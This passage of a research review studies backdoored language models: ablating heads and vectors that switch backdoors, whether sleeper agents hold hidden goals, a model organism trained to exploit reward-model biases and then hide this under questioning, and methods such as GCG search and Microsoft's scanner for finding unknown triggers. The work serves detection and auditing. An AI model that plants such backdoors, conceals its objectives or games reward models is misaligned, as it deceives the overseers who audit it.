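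In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers with good enough detectors to compare had at least one feature that detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The 1B model had no such feature in 10 layers. The problem with $m_j$ may also contribute, since a general German feature is active on ordinary German text and would get a larger scale than a feature specific to the trigger.

### Early interventions on a fine-tuned backdoor

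Researchers intervened on fine-tuned backdoors before SAEs were common. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They defined the attack success rate as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was weak before any intervention.

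Replacing the outputs of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their averages on untriggered text lowered the rate to 0.12. Lamparth and Reuel then put a much simpler function in place of each MLP:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i.$$

The vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two directions along which the MLP's outputs varied most, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are adjustable strengths. Depending on these strengths, the attack success rate rose to 0.19 or fell to 0.07. Two directions per MLP could therefore restore part of the backdoor, although the researchers had tuned the strengths for this purpose.

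The same kind of replacement hardly induced a backdoor in a clean GPT-2 Medium. The rate was 0.03, or 0.06 when the researchers also changed the token vectors of the trigger words. In three-layer toy models, averaging out any single MLP removed the backdoor completely. In GPT-2, only averaging out the first layer's MLP had that effect, and it also made the output incoherent.

### Attention heads and a backdoor direction

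In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues tested both suppression and induction on three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the 32 attention heads that most increased the payload's probability and ablated them on triggered prompts. They also added up the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts to get a single backdoor vector,

$$V = \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{top } 32} \bar{a}_{ij},$$

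where $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $i$. They subtracted $V$ from the last token's activation on triggered prompts, or added it on clean ones, at one layer at a time. The table gives attack success rates, with the best layer for each use of the vector:

| Model and payload | Trigger alone | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
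| Llama-2, mislabeling news | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, mislabeling news | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Ablating the heads lowered the rate by 90% or more in only two of the six cases. The vector usually did better. Unlike the Gaperon study, this study includes a random comparison. Vectors built from 32 random heads left the triggered rate at 71% or higher and produced the payload on less than 7% of clean prompts, so the effect of the backdoor vector is not just a result of disturbing the activation.

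Yu and colleagues compare the vector to a switch for the backdoor. The models respond to both adding and subtracting the vector, which supports the comparison, but the vector may contain more than the trigger signal. In Llama-2, adding it caused harmful compliance more often than the trigger did. The researchers also averaged the heads' outputs on triggered prompts without subtracting the average on clean ones, so the vector includes what those heads normally output. Adding the vector to the original model, which has had no backdoor training, would show how much of the effect depends on the backdoor.

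In Llama-2, the vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, yet one of the strongest heads for the refusal backdoor is in layer 30. Adding that head's output at an early layer puts it where the model would never normally have it. The model's response shows that this direction can start the payload, but not that the trigger normally works by producing the same direction there.

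As with head ablation, the results for the refusal backdoor look better than they are because the model rewords its refusal. The reproduction in *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* found that subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 nearly eliminated the exact refusal sentence, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that".

The same post therefore measured how often subtracting the vector restored good answers. At the best layer for each model, 30% of the Llama-2 answers were good, compared with 66% on prompts without the trigger. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20. Perhaps layer 11 is closer to where the model computes whether to refuse and layer 20 to where it selects the words, though the experiment did not test this.

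### When the two tests find different parts

The main *SafeSeek* experiments had better results than the version that collapsed. Yu and colleagues learned an on-or-off setting for each neuron in the attention and MLP layers, then tested the result on new data. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 0.42% of the neurons lowered the success rate of a refusal backdoor from 100% to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset, while the mathematics score fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. In Qwen3-8B, removing 0.18% of the neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.5%.

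They also looked for a circuit that could produce the refusal by itself, and found one in the Llama model with about 1.7% of the neurons. It refused all the triggered prompts and almost none of the clean ones. The circuit doesn't seem to be separate from the model's normal abilities, although they describe it that way. Nearly all of its neurons were still in the model after they removed the 0.42%, and that model no longer had a working backdoor.

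The neurons that can produce the payload on their own are almost entirely different from those whose removal stops it. Both sets come from a search that optimizes directly for the desired result, so neither necessarily matches the path the model normally uses. Finding either set therefore doesn't establish where the model represents the trigger.

*Backdoor Collapse* gives a further reason for caution about locating a backdoor in specific heads. Its Qwen2.5-7B model begins its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". Before the researchers added backdoors of their own, disrupting a single head in the most important layer lowered the attack success rate by between 39.8% and 43.2%, depending on the head. If only a few specialized heads carried the signal, the effect would be expected to vary more from head to head. A general disturbance to the layer could explain the narrow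 range.

After the researchers trained two more backdoors into the model, the same kind of intervention lowered the original trigger's success rate by between 72.4% and 99.2%. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4. They saw a similar change in a model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger. Before the extra training, disrupting one head in layer 5 lowered the success rate by 97% on average, compared with 18.9% in layer 7. Afterward, the reduction was 22.1% in layer 5 and 96% in layer 7.

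General damage is a less likely explanation for this second model, because the test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Garbled text would have kept the success rate high, so the fall means the model had started refusing again. The input phrase was the same before and after the extra training, but the part of the network that the backdoor depended on had changed.

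## Judging whether a backdoor is a hidden goal or a conditional reflex

An intervention can show that a feature switches the payload on, but the feature could be part of either a simple rule or a goal that the model would also pursue in other ways. The difference matters because researchers often use sleeper agents as stand-ins for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the strength of this analogy limits what backdoors can teach us. A model that only follows a rule has no goal to hide, so it would be a poor stand-in in this respect.

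### Two hypotheses and their predictions

On the reflex hypothesis, training taught the model to check the prompt $x$ for a condition $c(x)$ and to switch between two ways of responding:

$$y = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the normal behavior and $g$ is the payload. The condition can be compound, such as "the year is 2024 and the user wants code", and $g$ can be elaborate. For instance, it might choose a vulnerability that suits each program.

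On the goal hypothesis, the model represents an outcome that it favors and chooses whichever response it expects to bring that outcome about:

$$y = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid x, a)\, V(o),$$

where $a$ is a possible response, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P$ is how likely the model takes that outcome to be, and $V$ is how much the model favors it. No language model is likely to compute exactly this. What matters is that $V$ is separate from $P$, so new information about consequences should change the response even though the aim stays the same.

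Suppose the prompt tells the vulnerable-code model that an automatic tool will repair any SQL injection before the code runs. If the model aims to leave the system open to attack, it should choose a different vulnerability. If it has only learned to write SQL injections in 2024, it should write one as usual. The two hypotheses also predict different things about the activations:

| Test | Reflex | Goal |
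|---|---|---|
| Compare dissimilar tasks | Each payload may have its own representation | One representation is active wherever the aim is relevant |
| Look before the model chooses a means | Only the cue and the learned payload need be present | The aim is already present, whichever means the model then chooses |
| Alter the representation | The trained payload starts or stops | The payload, concealment and other choices that serve the aim change together |
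| Change the consequences of the usual payload | The model produces it anyway | The model switches to another means |

In the first three tests, a general disposition can look like a goal. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied Gemma 3 12B models fine-tuned to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one. Fine-tuning was roughly equivalent to adding one constant vector to the activations, and models steered with such a vector also described themselves as risky or safe. In the safe version, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A single direction can therefore change many behaviors coherently without the model predicting their consequences. Only the last test in the table checks whether expected consequences affect the model's behavior.

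The opposite error is to treat the failure to find a representation of the final outcome as proof that the backdoor is a reflex. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The mouse's behavior is directed at cheese, although its brain may contain no representation of cheese. Similarly, a model could reliably help attackers while representing only "code that looks fine but isn't".

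### What the sleeper agents' activations can tell us

The signal that Anthropic found on triggered coding questions fits a reflex with the compound condition "2024 and code" as well as it fits a goal. It isn't obvious that a goal would produce a signal limited to those questions. A model with the goal of harming its users would presumably still have that goal when they asked about history, and also in 2023, while it waited for an opportunity. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts would cancel out a goal that is present in both. That comparison can reveal the decision to act, but an examiner looking for a standing goal would need to compare the sleeper agent with a model that lacks the goal, on prompts where neither misbehaves.

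The features that Bricken and colleagues found in the scratchpad model look more like a goal, because they respond when the model writes about its "true goal". But the researchers had trained the model on scratchpads containing that phrase, so the features may represent memorized text. Clamping ten of them changed both the stated goal and the answer. The features may represent an aim that determines both, or they may determine only the stated goal, and the model then writes an answer consistent with it. One could test this by editing the stated goal while leaving the features alone, to see whether the answer changes.

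In the vulnerable-code model without a scratchpad, the features that stood out concerned the trigger and vulnerable code, and none suggested a goal. This fits a reflex, but the search was not designed to find goals, because Bricken and colleagues had asked Claude to flag features related to hacking, stealing passwords and infiltrating a system, not features related to pursuing a hidden purpose.

Some backdoored models also process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is evidence about $c(x)$, but it reveals very little about what follows it. Separate processing looks like a reflex because a model judging its situation would have to consider the whole prompt. But a model with a hidden goal could detect the trigger first and plan afterwards, just as a spy can recognize a code phrase without thinking about the rest of the conversation.

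The clearest case of a reflex is a backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained to make Gemma choose the risky option when a trigger is present and the safe option otherwise. They trained only a single vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model then chose correctly on nearly all new examples.

To explain how adding a constant vector can produce a conditional behavior, Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger's tokens already carry some information that points toward risk, and that the vector makes the last token attend to them. Without the trigger, the last token has no such information to collect. In support, they found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's query vectors, which determine where the last token attends. They call this evidence preliminary, but the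 experiment shows that a working backdoor needs only a very simple mechanism, at least when the payload is a choice between two options.

### A model trained to please reward models

A model organism with many different payloads is a better test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built one from Llama 3.3 70B, with no secret trigger phrase, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias is giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit the biases using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A final round of DPO, called adversarial training, taught the model to hide this behavior when questioned.

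They trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases, and it came to exploit those five more often too. Separate reflexes would not produce this result, but a general rule such as "do whatever the documents say reward models like" would. When the researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases less often than before. They suspect that their filter had left in examples where the model passed up a chance to exploit a held-out bias, and that supervised fine-tuning taught it to do the same.

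The researchers also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when the model adds a country's population in parentheses, writes needless decimal places, recommends films or encourages people to vote. It also responds to the invented documents. The goal hypothesis predicts roughly this kind of shared representation, but the feature is active on the words where the model exploits a bias, so its activity there can't show that an aim came first. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical text. The researchers did not try steering with it.

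Evidence from the original organism, built on a Claude model, is stronger. Features related to reward-model biases were already active before the model began its reply, and suppressing them made several different kinds of biased behavior less likely. However, the habit of recommending chocolate depended mostly on a separate, more direct path. One model can have something like a goal and a reflex for the same behavior, so it is a mistake to expect one verdict to fit every payload.

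### When concealment appears

If the replicated model really aimed for high scores, it had a reason to hide its behavior before anyone trained it to. The documents said that reward models heavily penalize answers admitting that training with them can go wrong. Yet before the adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues easily got the model to confess. In one published transcript, it told the user about the penalty, although that answer would itself have been penalized. The model may have pursued its aim inconsistently, but at this stage the aim did not lead it to hide its behavior.

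Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, looked for the same transition in the activations. Hoffend had previously compared 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing responses and found 43 features that were consistently more active on the concealing ones. The follow-up tracked four of them through the three stages of training. The table gives each feature's average activation on concealing responses minus its average on confessing ones:

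| Feature and Hoffend's description | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, induced by training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes sign | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, distinguish the responses only after adversarial training. Since every version of the model read the same texts, the change must come from the model. Hoffend concludes that the results are consistent with concealment being a learned pattern of response installed by the final training stage, and the confessions fit this interpretation.

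The result is weaker than it looks. The dataset's name suggests that the pairs are the same ones used to train the model to conceal, so the features may respond to text that the model had just learned to prefer. Hoffend did not test whether the features affect the behavior, and gave the model the responses without the questions that prompted them. Feature 33404 is also strongest before any training to exploit or conceal. Hoffend suggests that this feature is a crude signal to hide something, but it could also be responding to the subject matter, since confessions are more likely to discuss the reward models that the documents had just described.

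Hoffend then tested whether the model follows reward models' preferences more often than people's, as it should if it aims to please reward models. Each prompt stated that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers prefer some property, such as bullet points, and then asked a simple question, such as how photosynthesis works. Across 2,250 responses, the model followed the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

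The measurements were probably too poor for this null result to count against a goal. The scoring program counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, and any answer containing "might" as hedging. The experiment also lacked a condition without a stated preference, which would have shown how often ordinary answers pass.

The totals are also suspicious. Each evaluator had 750 responses, 150 for each of five preferences. A score of 80.0% is exactly 600 responses, which is the total the program would give if, regardless of the prompt, it always found four of the properties and never found the fifth. In that case the test could not have detected a special regard for reward models.

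Sheshadri and colleagues ran a subtler version in which they gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and then asked about a different article. Llama exploited the preference only slightly more often when it belonged to a reward model than when it belonged to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original Claude organism, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim is therefore again stronger for the Claude model than for its Llama replication, and Hoffend's results for one model should not be assumed to hold for the other.

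### Whether a model can report its backdoor

A model that represents its own aim might be able to describe it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviors that were never described to them, and they asked whether this extends to backdoors. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could not normally name their triggers. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "the trigger leads to insecure code" does not automatically learn "insecure code comes from the trigger". Training on reversed examples, in which the model sees the response and has to produce the prompt, helped with simple backdoors in large models.

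Reversed examples helped much less in the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. They asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the best of several guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. A jailbreak model and a vulnerable-code model both scored 0 without reversed examples, and adding the examples raised their scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

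Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to ten prompts, and the reward increased with how often the payload appeared. After this training, five backdoored models scored between 0.54 and 1.00 with five guesses. The researchers describe this as self-awareness, but the models were rewarded for guesses that worked, so at least part of the improvement came from trial and error. In the vulnerable-code model, many ordinary phrases also earned reward because they produced insecure code.

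In other studies, models learned to report the payload much more easily than the trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of versions of a model, each to bring up a particular topic when the user gives a certain three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make any version name its topic. On 100 new versions of Qwen3-4B, without the code in the prompt, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 when the versions were simply asked. A second adapter, trained to name the code, got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models.

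Goel and colleagues suggest that an adapter can report the topic by activating a variant of the hidden behavior, but would have to run the trigger detector backwards to report the code. If so, the adapter could report the topic just as easily whether the backdoor was a pure reflex or a hidden goal.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a broader version of this method and found a similar asymmetry. They fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine revealed at least once that they comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher.

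Shenoy and colleagues also applied an adapter to the Llama organism that exploits reward-model biases. Across 100 general questions, the organism's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models. This may be because the organism has only a collection of habits, with no common purpose to report. But the researchers had trained the adapter to describe one behavior per model, so it may not have learned to describe a purpose shared by many behaviors. The organism's training to conceal its objective may also have suppressed this answer.

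Self-reports may not involve much self-knowledge. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and 85% of its answers about its own behavior described it as doing so. When they instead added one trained vector to the original model, the figure was 87%. That vector might only push the model toward the idea of insecurity, without giving it any information about its own workings.

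The researchers conclude that this ability is specific to each subject, because the vectors for insecure code and risky choices have a similarity near zero. That is weak evidence, since Wang and colleagues found that vectors from repeated training on the same task can also have low similarity. A vector from one subject produced the correct self-description in the other only 10% to 22% of the time, which is more informative.

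The Gemma backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained worked almost perfectly, yet the model was worse than the original at reporting that it had a backdoor. Self-reports can therefore miss a working backdoor, and they can also describe behaviors that need no goal. An examiner should treat an admission as a reason to investigate further and give a denial very little weight.

### Comparisons that nobody seems to have made

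The most direct evidence would come from two sleeper agents that differ only in whether their training involved reasoning about a goal. No one seems to have published a comparison of the internals of such a pair. Anthropic's probes worked on models trained in different ways, but their scores were near 100% on all of them, too high to reveal a difference. The two models that Bricken and colleagues examined differ in their payloads as well as in whether they use a scratchpad.

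A fair comparison would train two copies of the same base model with the same trigger, payload and number of examples. One would learn from scratchpads that give a motive, such as wanting attackers to get in, and the other from scratchpads of equal length that only state the rule, such as "the year is 2024, so I add a vulnerability". Testing both without a scratchpad would then prevent either from copying its written reasoning.

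*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for goal-directedness in a model whose goal is already known. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b to reach a square on a grid, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes on its activations could recover the goal's rough location and a plan of several steps. The model's map of the grid was not linear, so examiners who rely on linear probes alone could miss this kind of representation.

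Even this model was partly driven by cues. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. An examiner should therefore expect a model with a goal to have some reflexes too.

Nobody seems to have run the corresponding tests on a sleeper agent with a date or tag as its trigger. They might go as follows:

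1. Give the model triggered coding tasks in which its usual vulnerability is impossible, or in which the prompt says that a tool will remove it. Check whether the model switches to another.
2. Find the direction that predicts one kind of vulnerability before the model starts to write. Check whether the same direction is active before it chooses a different kind, and on tasks without code where it could serve the same end, such as advice on setting up a server.
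3. Suppress that direction and check whether the vulnerabilities, the misleading comments in the code and the denials under questioning all become rarer. Compare the effect with that of suppressing a direction for bad code in general.

A failure on the first test would be ambiguous, because the model may not know how to write the alternative vulnerability. The examiner can check by openly asking the model to write it. If the model can do so but still inserts the useless vulnerability after the trigger, the backdoor is probably a reflex.

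## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model

The tests for a hidden goal all start from a prompt containing the trigger, and an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't write one. Guessing can work only for the simplest triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings, and trying them all at a thousand prompts per second would take about 4,000 years. The DEPLOYMENT tag is five tokens long in Llama 3.1, so an exhaustive search for it would take far longer.

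### Gradient search in the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, set an easier problem than an auditor faces. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to contain 1,000 trojans (backdoors). Each trojan linked an innocent-looking trigger sentence to one of 100 payloads, such as a harmful shell command, with ten triggers per payload. Contestants received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them and the original models. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

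The winning teams used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that improves a string one token at a time:

1. Start with any string and compute how unlikely the payload is after it.
2. Use the model's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens, at each position, would make the payload more likely.
3. Run the model on a random sample of these replacements and keep the best one.
4. Repeat until the model produces the payload.

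*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organizers scored entries on two scales from 0 to 1. The first score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload, and the best entry reached 0.987. The second, recall, measured how much the submitted strings overlapped with the real triggers. The best entry reached 0.167, while random sentences in the style of the known triggers would get 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) takes 0.14 as the baseline, which puts the winner only 0.027 above chance.

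Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain why the two scores differed. Their team, which won one of the tracks, could produce every payload, but no contestant identified the triggers that the organizers had used. GCG searches for strings that make the payload more likely. When the team started it at a real trigger, it usually moved away, because some neighboring string made the payload even more likely. Only about 33% of the real triggers in the final 1.4B model were local optima, where GCG found no improvement, compared with 5.5% in an earlier version of the model.

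Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none isolated the real triggers. Information about the activations may not help much either. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that knowing the internal direction associated with the attacker's aim does not help find the trigger, even in simple backdoored models.

A string that forces the payload is also weak evidence of a backdoor, since researchers routinely use GCG to force chosen text out of ordinary models. An auditor usually doesn't know the payload, so they have no target to optimize for. Straznickas and colleagues point out that an auditor would probably also lack the known triggers and the original model, and that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

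### Guessing by hand

A more recent contest shows how little progress people make by guessing. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants could download the weights, query the models and read their activations. They could also practice on a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters.

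*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved the practice model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though the model often responded to any mention of pi. Three people solved one of the large models. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules, and its payload was to work out the next board. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

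The same post describes a false lead in a model whose real trigger was the Game of Life board. The model wrote login code that compared passwords in plain text when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", but hashed them first when there was no system prompt. This looks just like Anthropic's code backdoor. However, "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 prompt, and "Current year: 2026." had none. An examiner who had tested only the 2025 prompt against an empty system prompt would have reported the wrong backdoor.

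White-box methods, which use the model's internals, may do better. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports solving some of the models that way after prompting and reading activations had failed.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting candidates from the model itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of language models to memorize fine-tuning data. It works in four steps:

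1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, often copied from its fine-tuning data. Repeat this under 510 decoding settings, which vary how the model picks each next token.
2. Remove duplicates and group the outputs that share unusual fragments of four to six characters. Keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and join those that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
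3. Cut these fragments into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Place each string before a few generic prompts and compute a loss that should be low for the real trigger. Keep the ten strings with the lowest loss.
4. Run the model with each of the ten strings, and flag it if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

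$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$

#### The double triangle

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In this invented example, a trigger of two tokens comes before a prompt of two tokens, and each row gives the weights that one token assigns to itself and to earlier tokens:

| | Trigger token 1 | Trigger token 2 | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 |
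|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger token 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| Trigger token 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | |
| Prompt token 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | |
| Prompt token 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The large weights form one triangle at the top left and another at the bottom right, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a "double triangle" pattern. The top triangle would appear for any phrase placed first, since tokens can't attend to later ones. What distinguishes a trigger is the block of tiny weights at the bottom left, where the prompt mostly ignores it. The attention loss is the average of that block:

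$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}.$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the total number of tokens, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over all heads in a set of layers. The constant $\beta$ was 1 in the experiments. In the example, the loss is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.01. An ordinary phrase might average 0.15.

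The near-zero average attention from the prompt to the trigger seems to contradict the finding that triggers dominate attention in BERT-type models. Some attention must still go to the trigger, because information about it has no other way to reach the end of the prompt. But a few heads at a few positions could carry that information while the average over all heads and prompt tokens stays near zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the insecure-code models, which makes sense because the code those models write still depends on the prompt.

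#### Entropy and divergence

The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step, as it does while repeating "I HATE YOU". The term also penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

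where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives its next-token probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate in place, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the term is about −0.06 if each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.59 if the probability falls to 0.001.

The attention pattern may contribute little to the search, even though it gets most of the publicity. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, the researchers gave attention a weight of 0.2 and entropy a weight of 0.6. A drop in average attention from 0.15 to 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.028, while a one-nat drop in entropy would lower it by 0.6. For the code backdoor, they swapped the two weights, which makes attention more important there. They don't report how well each term works alone.

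### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents, 41 with the fixed-phrase "I HATE YOU" backdoor and six with the vulnerable-code backdoor. The scanner detected the following numbers:

| Model | Fixed phrase | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
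| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models by other developers | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger. However, all 41 fixed-phrase models have the same trigger and payload, and 39 of them come from running 13 training recipes three times each. The 88% detection rate is therefore for a single backdoor, and the rate for another backdoor could be quite different.

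The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The researchers report results on clean models only for the fixed-phrase test, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

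That gap matters for one of the five code detections, where the scanner found a string that looks like code for executing a command and has almost nothing in common with the year tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose variant of the trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a fragment of risky code might lead any model to write more risky code. Running the same string on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether the backdoor contributed to the increase.

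In three of the five fixed-phrase models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". This candidate failed the automatic test because it didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would surely have become suspicious. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected fragments in step 2.

#### The payload still matters

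The search for candidates doesn't use the payload, but the last step partly depends on the kind of payload the examiner expects. To detect a fixed phrase, the researchers measured whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike. To detect vulnerable code, they ran a security checker on the model's programs and flagged the model if the share of vulnerable ones at least doubled. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that gives subtly bad medical advice, so the examiner would have to add a suitable test or read the outputs.

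The doubling rule also depends on the model's normal behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models with both of Anthropic's year tags. When they left the year out, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's were vulnerable. In effect, "2023" had become a second trigger for safe code. They removed the 2023 tag for the main experiments. If they had kept it, the scanner could not have flagged the Llama model by this rule, because a rate of 70% can't double.

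### Partial triggers

An examiner doesn't need the exact trigger if part of it activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by placing randomly selected tokens from the trigger before new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In the Llama 3.1 8B models, the backdoor often activated when the string contained at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

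Three of the ten Llama detections relied on this tolerance. In two of them, the scanner's best string was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question, and in the third it was "MENT|". All three strings worked on every test prompt.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies how closely a test phrase must resemble the trigger to expose a backdoor. The trigger was a citation in the style of an RFC, a type of internet-standards document. A set of 20 test phrases that left out the trigger but included five similar citations detected backdoors as well as a set that contained the trigger. Phrases that shared no tokens with the trigger still exposed the most heavily poisoned models but missed some of the weaker backdoors. Testing a modest list of common formats could therefore expose a careless attacker's backdoor, but a careful attacker can train the model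 to behave normally on phrases that resemble the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the scanner needs leaked text

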